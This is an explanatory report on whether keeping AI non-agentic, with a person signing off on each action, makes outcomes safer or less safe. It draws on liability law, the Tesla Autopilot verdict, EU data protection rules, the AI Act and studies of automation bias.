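# Does keeping AI non-agentic for accountability make it less safe?

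## What does it mean to keep an AI non-agentic so that a person stays accountable?

A non-agentic AI may advise or propose but cannot act until a person decides. An agentic AI takes consequential actions, often many in a row, without a person deciding each one. Many laws, companies and armed forces require non-agentic AI for important decisions. A common reason is accountability, since a person who makes a decision can be questioned, sued or blamed if it turns out badly. The restriction may or may not make the outcome safer. The person may catch the AI's mistakes, but may also miss them, delay urgent action or reject a correct recommendation.

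### Four ways to block a payment

Suppose an AI at a bank checks outgoing payments and finds one that looks like fraud. A retired customer is sending most of her savings to an account opened last week. The bank can arrange what happens next in at least four ways.

- Alert: the AI tells a clerk that the payment looks suspicious, and the clerk works out what to do about it.
- Proposal: the AI prepares a block and waits. The block takes effect only if the clerk approves it.
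- Veto: the AI blocks the payment unless the clerk stops it within, say, ten minutes.
- Automatic block: the AI blocks the payment by itself, and the clerk learns of it afterwards, if at all.

The AI is non-agentic under the alert and the proposal. The clerk's approval of a proposed block is a sign-off, meaning a person's formal approval of a machine's proposal before it takes effect. The veto is supervised automation, in which the machine acts by itself but a person must watch it, step in when needed and answer for the result. The automatic block is agentic, but only modestly. A more agentic system might also freeze the account, write to the customer and report the recipient without asking.

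The proposal and the veto could look almost the same on the clerk's screen, with one payment and two buttons, but they differ when the clerk does nothing. If she is at lunch, the proposal lapses and the savings leave the bank, whereas under the veto they stay. So under the proposal arrangement, a person decides on every block, but a payment may go through without anyone deciding to allow it.

A person also reviews only the payments that trigger an alert. If the AI flags 50 payments out of 100,000, nobody has looked at the other 99,950. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a similar gap in the European Union's data protection law. Article 22 restricts significant decisions that rely solely on automation, but it covers only the last step, so it can miss automated steps that narrowed the choice before any person saw it.

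SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, describes a ten-level scale of automation on which the four arrangements sit close together. At level 4 the computer recommends one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. A bare alert probably belongs slightly below level 4, since it recommends nothing. The boundary between non-agentic AI and supervised automation falls between levels 5 and 6. Although these levels are adjacent, the difference matters to anyone who wants a human to decide on each action, because at level 6 the computer can act without approval.

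The same AI can run at any of these levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the system's capability. They describe five roles for the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They also separate autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends partly on the tools the system has. A bank could let its AI hold payments for an hour without asking anyone, but give it no way to close an account. That AI would have high autonomy and low agency. Requiring sign-off is therefore only one way to restrict an AI, and limiting its tools is another.

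*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree and divides it into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Accountability rules mostly concern independent execution. In that sense, even a very capable model is non-agentic if a person must decide before anything it produces takes effect.

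### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and engineers usually discuss these arrangements in terms of a "loop", meaning a decision-making process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the term to a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Its best-known modern form comes from the debate on weapons. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines a human-*in*-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-*on*-the-loop weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-*out-of*-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. By these definitions, the clerk is in the loop under the bank's proposal, on the loop with the veto, and out of the loop with the automatic block. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person *over*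 the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. In the bank, that would be a manager who chooses how suspicious a payment must look before the AI blocks it, and who reads the monthly figures.

Sources define these terms differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, whether or not they are effective, so the veto clerk qualifies. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is very limited. A clerk with ten minutes to review 400 blocks would be in the loop by the first definition and effectively out of it by the second.

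Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which process is meant. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop the term, uses adaptive cruise control as an example. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance, which the driver only monitors. The ambiguity is worse with software agents, which may carry out dozens of steps for one request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. A customer therefore learns very little from being told that there is a human in the loop. It is more useful to ask what the person sees, what she can change, and what happens if she does nothing.

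### The accountability reason

People who defend the restriction often cite an argument from a slide in a 1979 IBM training course, that a computer should never make management decisions because nobody can hold it accountable.

The slide may well be genuine, but the only evidence for it is one photograph and the word of the person who posted it. As far as Willison (2025) could establish in his blog post *A computer can never be held accountable*, a Twitter user first shared the picture in February 2017 and later confirmed that it came from internal IBM training in 1979. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. Jonty Wareing tried to trace the page through the IBM Corporate Archives, but the reference desk searched several times and found nothing. Branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*,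 on IBM's website, opens with the line and attributes it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", but that is not independent confirmation if the archive cannot produce the manual.

The idea does not depend on the slide. DiNapoli quotes a 2024 page on which IBM recommends a human in the loop because this helps ensure that "an actual person is accountable" for what the AI does.

The slide's argument would exclude even a computer that never made mistakes. It also depends on an unstated premise, that the accountable person must be the one who makes the decision, rather than, say, the executive who chose to install the computer. People who accept this premise often worry about a "responsibility gap", meaning that when a machine decides, there may be harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

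Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is accountability enforced by law, usually through compensation or punishment. Moral responsibility is what makes blame fair, and it depends on what the person knew and could do. An organisation can make someone accountable by putting their name on a chart, but that doesn't make them morally responsible. If the bank wrongly blocks a house purchase, the clerk may have to explain it to her manager (accountability) and the bank may have to compensate the buyer (liability), but neither fact settles whether the clerk was to blame. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person might legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

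Preventing harm and keeping someone accountable are different reasons for involving a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces them to different histories. The idea of an operator who must prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, and the idea of one who must authorise consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In everyday use the two roles have merged, and the same person is supposed to do both.

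Preventing harm and keeping a person accountable can require different policies. If the bank's records showed that clerks approve nearly every proposed block, and that their rare refusals let through more fraudulent payments than legitimate ones, someone who cared only about harm should want to drop the sign-off. Someone who cared only about accountability would have no reason to, since a named person would still be answerable for each block. Conversely, a rule that delays every large payment to a new recipient by a day might prevent a lot of fraud without giving anyone a clerk to blame.

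The two reasons are connected because accountability can help prevent harm. Shavit and colleagues consider it a key goal of allocating accountability to give people an incentive to make harm rarer and less severe. They want at least one "human entity" to be accountable for each uncompensated direct harm, but that entity can be a corporation, so their principle does not require an individual to approve anything. Human Rights Watch likewise argues that a lack of accountability for autonomous weapons would weaken deterrence, and also that it would deny victims justice. The deterrence claim is about safety and could be disproved by evidence, whereas the justice claim would stand even if human approval prevented no harm.

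### Nine jobs for one person

There are reasons to involve a person besides preventing harm and ensuring accountability. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind, and they say the list is illustrative, not exhaustive. The bank examples are this report's own.

1. Corrective: the person improves the system's results, by fixing factual errors, adjusting for circumstances or countering bias. The clerk knows that the customer is buying a house.
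2. Resilience: the person is the backstop in a breakdown. The clerk shuts the system off when it starts blocking every salary payment.
3. Justificatory: the person supplies reasons that make the decision legitimate to those it affects.
4. Dignitary: the person's involvement shows respect, so that the customer is not merely an object of calculation.
5. Accountability: the person carries legal liability or censure.
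6. Stand-in: the person's presence is proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
7. Friction: the person slows the system down, which helps when speed itself is dangerous.
8. "Warm body": the person keeps a job.
9. Interface: the person helps customers deal with the system, for instance by entering their details.

One clerk may fill several of these roles at once, and the official reason for keeping the clerk may not be the real one. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals protecting their jobs tend to argue that they are needed to correct errors.

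The roles also require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who justifies a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it, but not necessarily the power to alter it. For a person who absorbs liability, "mere powerless presence" may be enough, as Crootof and colleagues observe. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

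In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman understood that the wrong station had control. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology faced any known consequences. The captain had formal authority over the ship but lacked the information he needed to use it. This arrangement provided someone to blame but did nothing to stop the collision.

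### What "less safe" means

From here on, a restriction counts as making an AI less safe if it leads to more expected harm from the person and the AI together than the same AI would cause when acting under other safeguards. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. In the bank example, harm includes stolen savings, wrongly blocked payments and delays.

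The definition treats the person and the machine as one system because testing each alone can mislead. Crootof and colleagues stress that such a system is more than the sum of its parts and can combine the weaknesses of both, with the human slowing the machine down while the machine's speed leaves the human no time to think. A clerk who judges payments well on her own may also judge them worse after seeing a machine's assessment because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

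"Other safeguards" might include a cap on the sums the AI can block, holds that expire, a quick appeal for customers and regular audits. Without them, the comparison would overstate how much sign-off helps, because a simple cap could have prevented some of the same disasters.

Comparing the non-agentic design with no AI at all also makes it look too good. Suppose clerks working alone leave customers with £10 million of harm a year. With an AI that proposes blocks for them to approve, the harm falls to £6 million. If the same AI blocked payments itself, under a cap and with a fast appeal process, the harm would fall to £4 million. The non-agentic design then prevents £4 million more harm than having no AI, but £2 million less than letting the AI act. A bank can use the first figure to decide whether to buy the AI, but it needs the second to see what it gives up by making the AI wait for a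 clerk. If the AI caused £9 million of harm when blocking payments itself, requiring approval would be safer by £3 million.

A design can be less safe in this sense and still be defensible. Crootof and colleagues accept that a regulator may want a person involved to serve other values, even if the system performs worse as a result. But then someone should be prepared to say how much extra harm is acceptable in exchange for accountability, and who would suffer it.

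## Who is liable when a person approves what a machine proposes?

Usually several parties are liable, in shares that depend on what each did wrong. They may include the person who approved the proposal, her employer and the company that made the AI. Her approval rarely frees the others of all liability, but it gives them an argument for paying less. In some fields, a person's approval also exempts the maker from rules that would apply if the machine acted alone.

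Five legal ideas do most of the work. The details differ between countries, and this is roughly how US courts apply them.

- Negligence: a person or company must pay for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. For a professional, that means the care of a competent member of the profession.
- Product defect: a maker must pay when its product injures someone because the design, the manufacture or the warnings made it unreasonably dangerous.
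- Employer's liability: an employer pays for the wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful.
- Intervening cause: someone else's later act comes between a mistake and the harm. It can release whoever made the earlier mistake, but usually only if the later act was unforeseeable.
- Shared fault: the court divides responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm, commonly in percentages.

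### An overdose, with and without a doctor

Product liability mostly covers injury and damaged property, and the blocked payment in the previous section's bank example causes neither. Suppose instead that a hospital uses an AI to propose doses of a blood thinner. The AI fails to account for a patient's failing kidneys and proposes four times the safe dose. A doctor approves it within seconds, along with thirty other proposals, and the patient suffers a serious bleed.

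The patient can sue the doctor for negligence. If the kidney results were on the same screen, a competent doctor would probably have noticed them. The hospital pays for the doctor's mistake if it employs her, and it may also have been negligent itself, for instance by giving her more proposals than anyone could read. The patient could also sue the maker, arguing that the design was defective. The maker could reply that the doctor's approval was an intervening cause, but this defence is weak if the maker should have foreseen that busy doctors would approve proposals unread. The maker has a better chance of reducing its share of the damages. If a jury puts the loss at $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the doctor and 40% to the maker, the maker pays $400,000 in a state where each party pays only its own share. Some states let the patient collect the full sum from either of them.

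If the same AI instead sets the patient's infusion pump directly, no employee approves the dose, so the hospital isn't liable for a mistaken approval. It can still be negligent if it chose an unsuitable system, failed to test it or ignored earlier overdoses. The maker can no longer share the blame with the doctor, so it owes the whole $1 million if the jury finds that the design was defective and everyone else was careful. Removing the approver therefore moves liability towards the organisations that built and installed the machine, and doesn't automatically create a responsibility gap in law.

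However, the patient may find this second case harder to win. She can show that a doctor approved four times the safe dose by using the medical record and another doctor's opinion. Proving that software was defective requires experts who can explain how it worked and what design would have prevented the overdose, and the maker holds most of the evidence. Sign-off gives an injured person a defendant she can identify, who is probably insured and whose mistake a jury can understand. This helps victims whether or not sign-off prevents many overdoses.

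### Moving liability away from the maker

A maker can use the doctor's role to protect itself in advance. Its contract with the hospital might require clinicians to verify every proposal and the hospital to reimburse the maker for any claim by a patient. The patient, who never signed the contract, can normally still sue the maker, but the contract determines who ultimately pays. Koppel and Kreda (2009) described this practice among sellers of medical record systems in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*. Contracts held clinicians responsible even for errors the software had contributed to, on the reasoning that a trained professional should have noticed them.

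US courts have a related rule for prescription drugs and many medical devices, the learned intermediary doctrine. A manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. The doctrine mainly concerns warnings, so a manufacturer that warned the doctor properly can still be liable for a defective design. It also assumes that the doctor can weigh the warning against what she knows of the patient. She can do that with a leaflet about kidney disease, but not with a general notice that an AI "may make errors", because she can't tell from it which of thirty proposals to distrust.

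Regulation can also depend on whether a machine advises or acts. In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device under the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress exempted some decision software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
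- It works from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision, not a patient's own.
- It is meant to let the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026 and relaxed one of its interpretations. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave a single specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

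The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible. The statute doesn't require anyone to measure how often clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, or how many errors they find when they do. An AI that proposes doses and displays the kidney results and its formula might qualify even if most doctors approve within seconds, whereas one that controls the pump would not. There is a case for regulating the first more lightly, since a doctor who sees the kidney results has at least a chance to stop the overdose. But the exemption could remove a regulator's check that might have found the error before any patient received the drug. Whether patients are safer overall then depends on how many errors doctors catch.

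### Reviewers who do not count

European data protection law gives companies a similar incentive to add a person to the decision process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

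Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its reach depends largely on what counts as human involvement. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that this involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, any company could easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee click to approve each decision.

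The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind in April 2023 to Uber's removal of drivers from its platform for alleged fraud. It found that the human involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied and Uber had to explain the logic behind the decisions. Uber had said that members of its risk team reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted that the decisions were not fully automated. In a parallel case the same day, the appeal court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about its drivers.

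In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the person and the machine belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it declined to give details, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it to the applicant.

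This partly closes the gap that Crootof and colleagues found in Article 22, which, read narrowly, covers only the last step of a decision. In the Uber case the judges examined what the reviewers had done, whereas in SCHUFA the court asked how closely the result followed the score. Under the SCHUFA approach, a very high approval rate could count against a company even if its reviewers were conscientious. This would be a problem for a company whose AI is usually right, because its reviewers should approve nearly everything it proposes.

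Neither ruling requires reviewers to be good at finding errors. If a reviewer has authority and thinks about each case, the decision can fall outside Article 22 even when the reviewer misses most of the mistakes. The person affected then loses her Article 22 right to contest it, although other law may still help. An automatic decision with an effective appeal might have protected her better.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

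The EU's AI Act addresses the quality of oversight more directly. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education, policing and medical devices. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build some oversight measures into the product and leave others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

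The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

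These provisions demand more than a rule that only requires someone to approve. A hospital that gave a doctor no way to reject a dose would not meet them. The duty concerning automation bias is weaker, because it requires only that overseers be aware of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act places this duty on providers, although much of the bias comes from the work setting, which deployers control. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still cannot reduce a doctor's caseload. They also doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the risk of over-reliance itself. They propose that the technical standards detailing the Act's requirements refer to current research on how people work with AI.

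The objection seems right to the extent that reviewers can know about automation bias and still miss errors. A doctor may understand the bias well and still approve an overdose. A test of how many planted errors reviewers find would be easier to enforce than a duty to be aware of the bias, and closer to what patients care about.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July delayed them, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The earlier date would generally apply to an AI that screens job applicants, and the later one to an AI inside a medical device.

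### The crash in Key Largo

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, which the driver supervises. The jury found against Tesla, and a judge upheld the $243 million verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that it was the first verdict by a US federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash.

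On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

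Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom set out the evidence in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Much of it counted against McGee. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. The instructions in the owner's manual were to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, with full attention.

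But McGee also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Its sensors had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

Tesla also had a record of how badly McGee supervised Autopilot. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was inattentive. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive to restore Autopilot, and carry on. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla allowed Autopilot to run on roads like this one, contrary to its own manual.

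Tesla's publicity gave a different impression of the driver's role than its manual did. In a commercial released before McGee bought the car, Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial or heard Musk's statements, and he didn't think they had influenced his purchase. The commercial and Musk's statements matter more for showing how Tesla presented the driver's role to the public.

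### Was the driver the only cause?

Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. Under the industry's guidance for this class of system, the driver decides when to use it and remains responsible throughout. Tesla said that calling Autopilot defective because it failed to prevent irresponsible driving would amount to demanding a foolproof product, which Florida law doesn't require.

The plaintiffs had to show a design defect, for which Florida has two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design. The plaintiffs' experts criticised Tesla for letting Autopilot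 run on unsuitable roads and for monitoring drivers poorly. They pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to the roads it was designed for. They also cited a 2017 recommendation by US crash investigators that makers build in such limits and detect inattention better.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Other drivers had crashed at the same junction without Autopilot, and people dropped phones in cars before Tesla existed. One of the plaintiffs' own experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in an ordinary car. The district court accepted that no design change could have guaranteed that he wouldn't. But a harm can have several legal causes if each is a substantial factor. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, and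 that McGee would probably have been more attentive under a better one. McGee admitted that he was responsible for driving safely, but this did not establish that he was solely responsible.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Reuters (2025) put the full compensatory award at $129 million and Tesla's share at about $42.6 million. Insurance Journal's lower figures, $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, add up to Tesla's share alone. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. That brings Tesla's total to about $243 million.

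McGee's 67% share comes to roughly $86 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so he does not owe that sum under the verdict, and neither does Tesla.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. One heading in its motion reads "McGee Was the Sole Cause of Plaintiffs' Injuries". Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reports.

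### The appeal

Tesla has appealed the verdict to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which could still overturn or reduce it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the case as pending.

In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and three other trade groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) identifies three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, cameras to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The brief argues that none of these was standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. Braking for hazards outside the lane might also have made cars stop unnecessarily and get hit from behind. The Chamber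 predicts that makers will offer fewer safety features if they must pay damages for offering one without several others.

The objection to extra braking is serious, because a feature that would have prevented this crash might cause others. It is much weaker against blocking driver assistance on unsuitable roads, as General Motors had already built its system to do. The brief also claims that McGee "overrode every safety feature", but the parties disputed before the trial whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brakes. A maker that fears liability for inattentive drivers can limit where driver assistance works, or suspend drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings, instead of withdrawing it.

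Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to set the judgment aside, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's $42.6 million share, punitive damages would be limited to about $128 million, and Tesla's total would fall to about $170 million. Three times the full compensatory award would be $387 million, far more than the punitive damages the jury imposed. McGee's share of the fault could therefore reduce both the compensation Tesla owes and the limit on its punitive damages.

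### How much the driver protected Tesla

McGee was close to an ideal person to blame, because he admitted his mistake within minutes, understood his duties and had ignored repeated warnings. Yet his role only partly protected Tesla. A maker that relies on a human supervisor can be liable for designing a product that predictably makes people supervise badly, especially if its own records show them doing so. The same reasoning might apply to the maker of the dosing AI if its logs showed doctors approving proposals in two seconds. This is an extrapolation from a trial judge's order, which doesn't bind other courts, and the appeal could undo the result.

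Having a driver to share the blame still saved Tesla about $86 million, even though he did nothing to prevent the crash. With no driver to blame, the jury might have found Tesla wholly responsible, and the company would then have owed the full $129 million in compensation. A company in Tesla's position therefore has a financial reason to keep a person legally in charge, whether or not that person makes anyone safer. The punitive damages, if courts uphold them, weaken that reason because they were more than twice what Tesla saved.

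The manufacturer is better protected when the injured person is the supervisor. *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, a post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog, notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that Benavides was unusual because the victim was a bystander. In most states, a person who bears most of the fault for an accident recovers nothing from anyone else. If McGee had been injured instead, and a jury had divided the fault in the same way, Tesla would usually have owed him nothing.

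## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

People catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they also approve many that they would not have made working alone, and they reject some correct output. Judging a reviewer therefore requires both her catch rate, which is the share of the machine's errors she stops, and her false override rate, which is how often she rejects correct output. A doctor who refused every dose an AI proposed would have a perfect catch rate, but she would also refuse every correct dose.

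People miss a machine's mistakes for different reasons in different jobs. The driver in Key Largo had to stay alert while his car did almost all the driving. The doctor with thirty doses to approve has plenty to do, but she may miss the dangerous one because nearly all the others are fine.

### Attention fades when little happens

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to care, but they missed more the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a shift, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. He had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report when it took a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according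 to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes three possible causes. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, want stronger evidence before they report one, or stop looking.

Researchers know more about how to reduce the decline than about what causes it. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed it, as did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the decline much smaller. Shorter shifts are therefore a well-supported remedy for jobs that consist mostly of watching. They may help the doctor with thirty doses less. *Vigilance and Target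 Detection* reports several experiments with complicated displays in which performance barely declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even with unlimited time. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a 14-person hospital radiology practice over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the practice's screening cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

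The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But doctors would presumably try harder when they think the patients are real, which would have narrowed the gap. The effect isn't universal. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a medical search task in which rare targets caused no extra misses, possibly because the task was easy.

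This matters for AI because a better system makes fewer mistakes, so its reviewers see them less often. Suppose an AI gets 100 of every 1,000 doses wrong and doctors miss 12% of the errors, so 12 wrong doses reach patients. An improved version gets only 10 wrong, but doctors now miss 30% of them, so three reach patients. Patients are much safer with the improved AI, but doctors now stop seven wrong doses per thousand, down from 88. These miss rates come from mammography and may not carry over to doses, but doctors would probably still miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports a similar pattern: people who searched images with a more accurate model did better overall but accepted more of its false alarms.

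### Following the machine

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to report it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine even though other evidence contradicts it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

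Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They put its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for monitoring tended to make more errors.

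Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits, though the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the students without it. But the aid made them worse at noticing its failures, which is the task a human supervisor is supposed to perform.

Experts also miss a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%, so even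 they got most of these cases wrong.

### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which might be harder to resist than a category on a screen. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

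Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Training and free choice clearly did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice. But no group worked without the AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of being misled by bad advice from the effect of losing the help that good advice would have given.

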